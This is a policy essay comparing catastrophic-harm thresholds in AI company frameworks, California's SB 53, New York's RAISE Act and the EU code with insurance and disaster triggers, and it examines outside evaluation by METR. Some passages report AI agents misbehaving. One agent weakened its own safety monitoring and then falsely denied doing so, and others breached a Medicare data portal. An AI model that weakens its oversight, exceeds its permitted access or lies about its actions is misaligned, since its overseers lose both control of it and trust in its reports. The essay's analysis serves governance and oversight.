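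There may be a good reason for this in biology, where anyone who can make and spread a contagious pathogen could kill either number of people. The argument is weaker for chemical weapons and hacking, where the damage depends more on the attacker's resources. It seems more likely that OpenAI kept the capability thresholds from its older framework and that the new harm figures had little influence on them.

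The newer framework also paraphrases California's law loosely. SB 53 counts people killed or seriously injured, but OpenAI's version counts only deaths, as does a California Assembly committee analysis from September 2025. The difference would matter for an attack like the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, which killed 14 people. One medical count classed 54 patients as critically or severely ill and 984 as moderately ill. If a model had given the attackers expert help, the attack would probably have narrowly passed California's threshold but fallen far short of 50 deaths. OpenAI's definition only "includes" risks on that scale, so it doesn't rule out an attack like this one, and the company has to follow the statute anyway.

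### Anthropic's "plain meaning"

Anthropic's policy originally included numbers in its definition of catastrophic risk, but the company later dropped them. The first version (Anthropic, 2023) defined catastrophic risk as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It counted only harm that a model directly caused and that would not have happened without the model. A footnote excluded broader social processes in which AI plays an indirect part. OpenAI's first framework, published three months after Anthropic's first version, used the same dollar figure but described casualties only as "many individuals". OpenAI changed this to "thousands" in 2025.

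Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, uses "catastrophic risk" in its "plain meaning" to refer to the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. The policy explicitly does not adopt a statutory definition and leaves SB 53's numerical thresholds to a separate compliance document. When Anthropic published that document in December 2025, it said it kept the two separate because the voluntary policy is supposed to describe best practice, even where this goes beyond the law or differs from it.

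The plain meaning of "catastrophic" is a weak standard. After the World Trade Center attacks, courts spent years deciding what "occurrence" meant in contracts that left it undefined, and "catastrophic" is vaguer. The policy's examples also suggest a much higher threshold than the 2023 numbers. A chemical release that killed 3,000 people in one city would have met the old definition, but it would not threaten humanity's existence and probably would not destabilise global systems. Yet one of the policy's capability thresholds concerns help with known chemical and biological weapons that have "serious potential for catastrophic damages". Read literally with the footnote, that phrase would exclude almost every known chemical weapon, which Anthropic surely does not intend.

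The threshold for novel weapons does include a benchmark for harm. It applies to models that could replace the few hundred specialists able to develop such weapons, and a footnote specifies weapons with consequences "comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19". Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from February, had referred to damage "far beyond" that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Anthropic lowered the level of harm when it revised the threshold in May, though nobody can tell by how much.

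A past disaster is easier to picture than a numerical threshold but less exact. Governments reported about seven million deaths from COVID-19, while the WHO estimated almost 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone. The pandemic also cost trillions of dollars, and the footnote does not specify whether economic consequences count. This vagueness would make a bond contract unworkable, but it matters less here because nobody could forecast the toll of an undeveloped weapon to within a factor of two.

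### Google and the other developers

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses two grades of harm. A model reaches a "tracked" capability level if it could pose a heightened risk of significant but not severe harm, and a "critical" level if the harm could be severe. The glossary added in this version defines the two levels using the words "significant" and "severe" but gives no number for either.

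Google assesses the remaining risk at both levels, but only a model at a critical level also needs a safety case, a structured argument that the company has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. The amount of proof required therefore depends on a distinction between two undefined terms.

Several of Google's critical levels use the phrase "additional expected harm at severe scale". In statistics, a 1% chance of 100,000 extra deaths and a certainty of 1,000 extra deaths have the same expected harm. A reader cannot tell whether Google would treat them alike, or whether 1,000 deaths is severe. Google concedes that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis" because the science is still developing.

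Meta's framework of July 2025 described catastrophic outcomes as large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible. It listed scenarios, such as the spread of known biological weapons to less skilled people, but set no minimum toll. Microsoft's and Amazon's frameworks of February 2025 also described dangerous capabilities without giving a figure for deaths or dollars.

xAI did give numbers. Its framework of August 2025 dealt with events that could cause more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage through weapons of mass destruction or attacks on critical infrastructure. But its condition for releasing a model was about something far easier to measure: the model had to answer fewer than one in 20 of the restricted questions in a test.

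### Why the numbers trigger nothing

xAI and OpenAI use their harm numbers only to determine which dangers their policies cover. OpenAI uses its figure of thousands of deaths to decide which areas of capability to track. After that, its decisions depend on whether a model reaches the High or Critical capability level. OpenAI's tests don't estimate deaths, and no rule requires the company to act when an estimate passes a certain point.

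The developers' main reason is that they have to act before the harm occurs, so they need something they can test for in advance. Anthropic adds that, because AI is changing so fast, it cannot yet specify in advance which tests will show that a risk threshold has been passed. It asks for strong arguments about safety instead.

These are good reasons for making the trigger a capability, but they don't explain why the harm level should be vague. A definite level lets outsiders check whether the capability thresholds are set sensibly, as investors can when a modelling firm tells them how often a storm will reach a given pressure. *Responsible Scaling*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, made this point in 2024, recommending that Anthropic and its rivals define verifiable risk thresholds, with tolerances for deadly accidents in other industries as a guide. To make the comparison, IAPS had to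 turn Anthropic's "thousands of deaths" into a number, and it chose 1,000 or more.

### How legislators reached 50 people and $1 billion

California's first attempt, SB 1047, used the term "critical harm" for mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and for mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes that a model committed with little human oversight. The term also covered other grave harms of comparable severity. The bill did not define "mass casualties". Its threshold had more force than those in later laws, because the bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, mainly because it regulated models based on their size and cost instead of how people used them.

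SB 53 followed in 2025, with duties to publish and report but no power to block a release. In July, a California Assembly committee analysis gave the threshold as more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. By September, the casualty threshold had fallen to 50, while the damage threshold was unchanged. The Tokyo attack would probably have fallen below the July threshold, unless "serious injury" included some patients doctors classed as moderately ill.

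New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage, and barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would bring it into line with California's SB 53. The amended act, due to take effect in January 2027, uses SB 53's thresholds and no longer contains the deployment ban.

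Every threshold that combines people and money implies an exchange rate between them. At 100 people or $1 billion, one casualty counts as much as $10 million of damage. California's change to 50 people raised that to $20 million. For comparison, the US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at roughly $14 million. If OpenAI's higher threshold starts at 2,000 people and $200 billion, it implies about $100 million per person, so economic harm alone has to be very large to meet it. None of the texts contains an explanation of its rate, and the drafters may simply have picked round numbers.

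### The limits of SB 53

The thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion apply only if the harm comes from a model that does one of three things:

- gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

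SB 53's condition about human oversight excludes cyberattacks that people direct, however much damage they cause. Suppose a criminal gang uses a model to write and spread software like NotPetya, which caused $10 billion of damage worldwide by a White House estimate. If the gang directs each stage, the attack falls outside the definition, even though the same attack would count if the model ran it alone. SB 1047 and OpenAI's newer framework are both wider. SB 1047 would have covered a model that gave precise instructions for an attack on critical infrastructure, and OpenAI's framework covers models that make sophisticated attacks easier for malicious people.

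The list has no catch-all clause. A manipulation campaign that set off deadly riots would not qualify unless the model had escaped someone's control. Sixty suicides after separate conversations with a chatbot would not qualify either, and they would also fail the single-incident requirement.

Besides publicly available information, the law excludes lawful activity by the federal government and harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. "Property" includes intangible property, so stolen money and destroyed data can count towards the $1 billion. The law expressly excludes lost equity value, so a fall in share prices does not count. That seems sensible, since one alarming announcement can cut a company's market value by billions without damaging anything.

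These limits make the law more predictable and spare developers from assessing every way that software can hurt people. But they also produce basis risk, because a disaster can exceed the numerical thresholds many times over and still not be a catastrophe under the law.

### Europe's risk tiers

The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk without harm numbers, as a large effect on the European market, public health, safety, fundamental rights or society that can spread at scale. The code of practice of July 2025, which companies may sign to show that they comply with the Act, leaves companies to set the thresholds. Signatories must establish "clear and measurable thresholds" for the systemic risk they will accept and explain how these guide their decisions, according to the measure set out in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025).

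Companies normally do this with risk tiers, which they must define at least partly by model capabilities. At least one tier must be above any the model has reached. This rule is useful because a company whose model has passed its highest threshold has no higher threshold to test against. The code also requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation, which SB 53 omits. OpenAI added this category to its newer framework but calls its approach exploratory and has set no detailed tiers for it.

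Companies that set their own tiers can update them as the technology changes. However, two signatories can accept quite different risks, and regulators have no common level of harm to compare them against.

### The texts side by side

The table compares the main documents on each part of a trigger. New York's amended act and SB 53 are similar enough to share a column.

| Part | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Anthropic, version 3.4 | Google, version 3.1 | SB 53 | EU code |
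|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | People dead or gravely injured; economic damage | Deaths; property damage or loss | None fixed | "Significant" and "severe" harm | People dead or seriously injured; property damage or loss | Mainly model capabilities |
| Measurer | Company leaders, with an internal advisory group | The same | Chief executive and a responsible scaling officer | Internal governance bodies | The developer, then the attorney general and courts | The company, under the EU's AI Office |
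| Level | Thousands; hundreds of billions of dollars | More than 50; $1 billion | "Plain meaning"; COVID-19 for novel weapons | No number | More than 50; more than $1 billion | Each company sets its own |
| Event definition | None | Single incident | None | None | Single incident | None |
| Attribution | Not possible with the tools of about 2021 | Model materially contributes | For novel weapons, compared with the best AI of 2023 | For misuse, compared with no generative AI | Model materially contributes, through listed conduct | Risk stems from the model |
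| Shape | Two capability levels | Three capability tiers | Four capability thresholds | Two grades of harm | All-or-nothing | Tiers |
| What the harm level decides | Which risks to track | Which risks to assess | What the policy covers | Whether a model needs a safety case | What developers must assess and report | No common harm level |
| Revision | Company | Company, with public notice | Board approves | Company, after a yearly review | Legislature | Company, with notice to the AI Office |

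The company columns are weakest on the event definition. A voluntary policy can work without one, because nobody has to decide after a disaster whether it met the policy's harm threshold. SB 53 needs a definition, but its only one is the phrase "single incident." It has no hours clause to group a series of attacks into one incident, and no independent calculation agent. The developer first decides for itself whether it has something to report, and the question would reach a court only if the attorney general sued.

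### The numbers beside those of insurers and agencies

| Threshold | People | Money | What it can lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| US terrorism certification | – | More than $5 million insured | Access to the federal programme |
| FEMA indicator, state of 10 million | – | $20.1 million of public costs | Evidence for federal aid |
| PCS catastrophe, United States | A significant number of policyholders | More than $25 million insured | A serial number and loss estimate |
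| Pandemic bonds, riskier class, coronavirus | 250 deaths, with other conditions | – | Investors lose money |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | "Mass casualties" | $500 million | A ban on release |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Assessment and reporting duties |
| xAI, August 2025 | More than 100 deaths | More than $1 billion | Coverage by the policy |
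| PCS catastrophe, Japan | – | $2 billion insured | A serial number and loss estimate |
| EU Solidarity Fund, largest economies | – | More than €3 billion (2011 prices) | An application for aid |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Coverage by the policy |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Comparable to COVID-19, so millions of deaths | Not specified | Stronger safeguards |

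The $1 billion damage threshold in California's SB 53 is 40 times PCS's threshold for a catastrophe, but natural disasters often reach it. The United States had 27 weather and climate disasters that cost at least $1 billion in 2024, and few of them killed 50 people. Disasters therefore meet the law's dollar threshold more often than its casualty threshold. The dollar threshold will also get easier to reach, because the law doesn't adjust it for inflation.

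OpenAI's higher threshold, "hundreds of billions" of dollars in damage, exceeds what any of the insurance arrangements in the table could pay. Even Hurricane Katrina, which caused about $125 billion of damage at 2005 prices, fell short of it. The federal terrorism programme is capped at $100 billion a year, and the world's catastrophe bonds total less than $70 billion. Insurers choose triggers at which their money will still be useful. OpenAI chose its threshold to identify the worst dangers, and a company can try to prevent those without being able to pay for the damage. But a threshold that high would be a poor way to decide when to report an incident or compensate victims.

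### Which incidents developers must report

Reporting duties are the part of the law most like an insurance trigger, because they usually begin after something has gone wrong. SB 53 sets different levels of harm for different causes. If a developer loses control of a model, or an intruder gains access to its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), a single resulting death or bodily injury is enough to require a report. The threshold of 50 people applies to the remaining category, harm resulting from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".

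That phrase has two plausible readings. Suppose terrorists use a model's help to make a nerve agent that could have killed thousands, but it kills 20. On one reading, the developer does not have to report the attack, because the harm fell below the threshold. On the other, the catastrophic risk was the danger of mass death, and it materialised when the terrorists released the agent, even though few people died. The second reading would give the state more warning. A cautious developer would report either way, but the law should not leave that choice to developers.

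If the nerve agent fails to disperse and hurts nobody, even the second reading requires no report. SB 53 also requires no report of stolen weights until somebody has been hurt. The WHO's rules are stricter about warning signs, since a government must report a single case of smallpox. Anthropic (2026) proposes federal legislation that would remove SB 53's injury condition and make the theft itself reportable. The proposal defines catastrophic risk less exactly than California does, referring to "significant death, injury, or damage" without giving figures, though a footnote recommends a definition in line with SB 53.

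The deadlines vary as much as the harms. SB 53 normally allows 15 days, but only 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. New York allows 72 hours. The EU code sets its deadlines by the type of harm:

| Serious incident under the EU code | Deadline for a first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights | 5 days |
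| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

In Europe, a single death meets the threshold if an AI model was involved, whatever the model was doing. This will cover far more events than California's law does, including some that have little to do with catastrophe. To handle this mismatch, OpenAI uses broader definitions in its internal incident plan, then checks each incident against the laws that may apply. Its framework sets no numerical thresholds of its own for incidents.

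The policies and laws set few thresholds between one death and thousands. In 2024 the OECD tried to supply a common scale. It defined a serious AI incident as one that leads, for example, to a death or the disruption of critical infrastructure, and an AI disaster as a serious incident that may test or exceed a community's capacity to cope with its own resources. It gave no figures for either grade. The disaster definition is close to the Stafford Act's test for a major disaster, and is as hard to apply without a measure of capacity.

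Researchers who collect reports of AI harm face the same gap. The AI Incident Database, a public archive run by a nonprofit, accepts harms and near misses of any size, so its total is a poor measure of severity. No counterpart to PCS publishes estimates of AI losses that others could write into contracts and laws. If an AI system caused about $1 billion of damage today, the state's first estimate could well come from the company that built the system.

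## How AI thresholds have worked in practice

AI companies have used capability thresholds for only about three years, and they chose the thresholds and most of the tests themselves. There is no comparable group of developers without thresholds. The record can therefore show what companies do when a model comes close to a threshold, but not whether the thresholds have prevented any harm.

### Crossings that nobody could rule out

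When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it switched on a stricter set of protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), including filters that block questions about weapons and better security against theft of the model. The threshold for these protections was the ability to give people with basic technical training significant help with such weapons. Anthropic had not ruled out that Opus 4 had this ability, though it had not concluded that it did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required it to treat a model as having passed the threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it.

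The main evidence was a small trial in which people without expertise spent up to two days planning how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%. That is a large improvement, but a written plan is still far from a weapon. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but that passing them did not show that the risk was high. It had also supported a long laboratory trial, which gave ambiguous results. Such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

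OpenAI took the same approach in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry. It said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, though it had warned earlier that year that its models were close to doing so. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution. Its September ruling that Astra had reached Critical differed because OpenAI had positive evidence of the ability.

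Famine analysts can also act on incomplete evidence when war prevents a survey, but only if an area has clearly passed two of the three famine levels. Anthropic's rule applied whenever there was no proof of safety, even if there was also no proof of danger. A developer can normally stay below a threshold by not testing very hard, but under this rule thin testing counted against the developer, which gave it a reason to test thoroughly.

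The rule is practical only while the developer can build the required safeguards at a reasonable cost. Anthropic found the cost of ASL-3 reasonable. For higher levels, it quoted a RAND report's assessment that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible". A company that must assume the worst but cannot build the required safeguards has to stop.

### The 2026 rewrite

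Anthropic changed its policy before it reached that point. Until February 2026, it had publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 of the policy separates the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt regardless of what its competitors do from those it recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to adopt alone. The recommendations now include protection against theft by states, which the old policy required at its highest threshold for AI research.

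Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes the reason as a collective action problem. If one careful developer pauses to build safeguards and the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections determine how fast the field moves, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

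*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, argues that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had passed one of the higher thresholds, because doing so would have brought very costly safeguards or a pause. Economic theory predicts this pressure to stay below a burdensome threshold.

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first. They worried that Anthropic was now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks and that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They also thought a company that blames weak regulation should campaign harder for stronger rules. On balance they came to favour the new version, because they had never expected Anthropic to pause and preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. The old promise also had an escape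 clause in a footnote, which many readers had missed.

Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode was less forgiving, and listed the rewrite among the actions that made him doubt Anthropic's commitment to safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company needed the flexibility and had made other, costly decisions for safety (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*).

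The collective action argument is plausible, but it was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the commitment and was still far from the thresholds that would make it hard to keep. Since then, the company had learned that governments were slow to act and that its tests gave unclear results.

An insurer that did this would be changing its terms as a storm approached. Lloyd's also rewrote its cyber wording after NotPetya, but only for policies that had not yet started, and customers could refuse to buy them. Anthropic's promise had no buyer who could insist on the original terms. But the first threshold for a new technology will contain mistakes, and FEMA's long failure to update its damage indicator shows that leaving a threshold unchanged also does harm.

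### Twice the rate of progress

The rewrite also replaced Anthropic's two thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. The lower one was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic decided Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but said ruling it out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Version 3.0 removed the threshold two weeks later.

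Dropping that threshold made little practical difference by itself. It would have required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had, and a written case that the company had reduced the risks from models with misaligned goals to an acceptable level. Anthropic had already begun to publish similar reports. Its changes to the remaining threshold, which it has revised twice since February, are more important.

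Under version 3.4 a model can cross this threshold in two ways. One is to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has three conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would otherwise expect, and at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
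- It is plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even faster acceleration.

"Twice the rate" demands more than it may seem to. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient. Together they give a ninefold "effective scale-up". Two normal years give 9 × 9 = 81, so doubled progress means an 81-fold scale-up in one year. If progress runs at s times the normal rate,

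yearly scale-up = 9^s

An 18-fold scale-up looks like a doubling but is only about 1.3 times the normal rate.

If computing power still grew threefold, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient in a year, which is three normal years of improvement, for the combined gain to reach 81-fold. Researchers would have to work more than three times as fast, because they also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling overall progress takes four to nine times as much research labour, and perhaps ten times once the easier ideas have run out. Her figures are only a rough guide, because they come from a very simple model in which labour and computing power matter equally.

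Each revision ruled out an easier way to meet the threshold. In April Anthropic specified that doubling researchers' productivity was not enough. In July it added that the threshold would not be met if AI were only offsetting a slowdown from other causes, even if progress was dramatically faster than it would have been without AI. The clarification is reasonable because Anthropic wants the threshold to detect the start of rapid self-improvement, not steady progress, but the company also benefits from a threshold that is harder to reach.

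#### A reading just below two

In August 2026 Anthropic published a Risk Report, the regular assessment that its new policy requires. In the public version, the company acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it still considered a true figure above two plausible. METR, which saw the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it.

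METR then spent eleven weeks inside the company. It estimated that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Index scores and effective scale-up are different measures, but if they moved together, the confidence interval would correspond to a 27-fold to 470-fold scale-up a year in Anthropic's example.

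METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In its stock market listing documents, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but was speaking for herself, thought it already had.

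Mexico had the same trouble with Hurricane Patricia, when $50 million depended on a few millibars of air pressure that nobody could measure reliably. But Mexico's contract named the data, the formula and an independent agent to apply them. Anthropic's threshold depends on what the company expects, finds plausible and considers likely, so two honest people with the same figures could reach different conclusions.

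If Anthropic decides that a model has crossed the threshold, it must obtain an outside review of any Risk Report with significant redactions. It must also delay development if it has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. To its credit, Anthropic has already allowed outside reviews that were not required, but it still decides when they become compulsory.

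### Standards that depend on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind's framework has a less explicit provision, which lets the company consider other available models when it judges the risk of its own.

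Anthropic's old escape clause similarly let the company lower its high starting standard if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Under the new policy, Anthropic starts from a lower standard and promises to raise it in some circumstances. For example, if every competitor with highly capable models can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, Anthropic will match their safeguards or delay its own models until it can.

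Under such clauses, a company judges a model by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond what other models already pose. If terrorists can get the same help from a competitor's unprotected model, withholding its own model loses the company customers and adding safeguards costs it money, but neither makes anyone safer.

Judging each model by its marginal risk can cause a problem when every developer does it. Suppose five companies have equally capable models, any one of which would give terrorists a 1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe. The terrorists need only one model, so a second adds no risk. Each company can truthfully say that its marginal risk is zero, given the other four, but together they have created a 1% annual risk that none takes responsibility for. If the models are not perfect substitutes, each does add some risk, and a company that wants to release its model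 has an incentive to understate it. The company must also judge its competitors' safeguards, usually with little information.

Anthropic's policy tries to limit this. The company must acknowledge when it considers the absolute risk significant, even if its own contribution is small. If marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the Risk Report. These rules make the reasoning visible, but only an agreement or law that binds all five companies could solve the five-company problem.

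An industry-loss trigger in insurance has a similar weakness when it is based on too few companies, because each one then has a large influence on the index. Only a few developers build the most capable AI models, so each one's behaviour strongly affects the standard for the rest. The AI standard is also less stable, because one developer's weaker safeguards can give another a reason to weaken its own, whereas a rise in one insurer's losses does not cause losses at another.

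### Who does the measuring

Developers still do most of the judging themselves. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a review by Claude of the report's misalignment assessment, which is itself about Claude models.

METR has examined the company's claims several times. In May, METR (2026) found that the first Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a small staff survey with overly coarse questions. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities. METR still thought that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. When a model exceeds what a test can measure,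 an independent tester has to rely on judgement, much as the company does.

In its August Risk Report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk was low in METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They based this mainly on the limits of the models' abilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They considered the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

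The agreement that the risk is low is worrying. If the risk is low mainly because the models are not capable enough to do much harm, that conclusion will stop being true as they improve, and the same methods may not show when this happens.

What METR may see and publish has changed quickly. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September under one arrangement, and the next two reviews each had different terms:

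| METR's work | What it had to go on | Anthropic's rights over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Company data and a questionnaire, an interview, ten working days of testing | Could review and edit it |
| Misalignment review, October 2026 | The internal Risk Report alone | Could veto or redact it, but made no redactions |
| AI research assessment, November 2026 | Eleven weeks inside the company, extensive private data, about 15 interviews | Could redact non-public information |

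According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic used its redaction rights in November to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company wanted to protect information that could help other AI developers move faster. This is a serious reason, because publishing ways to speed up AI research could increase the risk that METR was measuring. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing. But although this was the deepest look at the company, readers have to take the conclusion largely on trust.

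Anthropic and OpenAI have both made such access more permanent. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff had access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names four groups, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

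Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because METR is too small, has too many social ties to AI companies and has no authority that Anthropic cannot withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. But it has also published findings that must have been unwelcome to Anthropic, and it took no payment for the November assessment. The lack of authority is therefore a stronger objection than the social ties, because bank supervisors, unlike METR, can rely on the law if they are shut out.

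A developer that rates its own model is like the sponsor of an indemnity bond that adds up its own losses without a reviewer. Embedded assessors provide part of that review, but they have less power than a calculation agent. When AIR ruled on Hurricane Patricia's pressure, investors lost $50 million whether or not they agreed. METR can tell the public that a threshold has probably been crossed, but Anthropic can still keep its own rating.

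### Incidents far below the threshold

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not tell the government until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, mostly from May and June, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

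None of this comes close to the harm thresholds in company policies or in California's law. SB 53 almost certainly did not require a report on the Medicare breach, because nobody died or was injured. It is less clear whether the law covers a case OpenAI described on October 20, in which an agent took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring and then falsely denied having done so. SB 53's clause on models that deceive their developers might apply, but only if the behaviour showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI said the behaviour might be harmless over-persistence but that the company had no satisfying explanation for it.

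Small events can still show that a company has misjudged its model or its safeguards. The Hugging Face breach showed that OpenAI had underestimated its model, and an error at Anthropic showed that the company had misjudged its safeguards. Anthropic left its bioweapon filters off for eleven months, in 133 million exchanges between contractors and its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August Risk Report and, because of it, lowered its rating of its earlier protection against known chemical and biological weapons.

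At least one policy already takes account of small events. Anthropic must report noteworthy departures from the safeguards it described in its previous Risk Report, whether or not they caused harm. This is more useful than a rule based on harm, because a missing filter is equally dangerous whether or not a terrorist notices it. But Anthropic decides what is noteworthy, and none of the main company policies appears to specify a number or type of incident that would force a new assessment of a model. FEMA, by contrast, considers a state's other recent disasters, and some catastrophe bonds pay out based on a year's total losses.

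The slow disclosure to Australia resembles the WHO's delay over Ebola in 2014, when officials had early warnings but no formal step between saying nothing and declaring a full emergency. But each Ebola case could infect more people, so a rising count in June was direct evidence that the epidemic would be larger by August. A breach of a health portal doesn't grow into a biological attack, and we might learn little from a hundred breaches about whether a model could help with such an attack.

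Incident counts are also hard to interpret without knowing how much the agents were used. If a company runs twice as many agents and finds twice as many breaches, its models may be no more dangerous than before. The count may also rise because the company has started to look harder, which is partly good news. Flood insurers can divide their claims by the number of houses they cover. To do the same for OpenAI's 19 cases, an outsider would need to know how many tasks its agents had carried out and what share the company had checked.

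## Limits on the probability of catastrophe, and estimates for AI

Harm thresholds leave out probability, but insurers, aircraft makers and nuclear operators have worked for decades under rules that limit both the severity and the probability of an outcome.

### Insurers, aircraft and reactors

European insurers must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement*, from the EU's insurance supervisor, EIOPA, reproduces the law, which sets a confidence level of 99.5% over one year. The requirement covers every risk the insurer can quantify, including those from policies it expects to sell in the next 12 months. If an insurer has a 1-in-200 chance of losing at least €800 million more than it expects to, it needs €800 million of capital. It may insure more coastal houses, but it must raise more capital to cover the added risk.

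Over 20 years, an insurer that only just meets the rule has roughly a 10% chance of a year that wipes out its capital. Regulators can accept this because an insurer's failure mostly costs money.

Aviation's limit is far stricter, at one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) points out that this is equivalent to one in 114,155 years of continuous flight. US officials derived the figure from the accident record. Airliners had suffered about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused roughly a tenth of them, so the officials took one per ten million flight-hours as the target for all system failures together. They then assumed that an aircraft had about 100 ways to fail catastrophically, and divided this target by 100.

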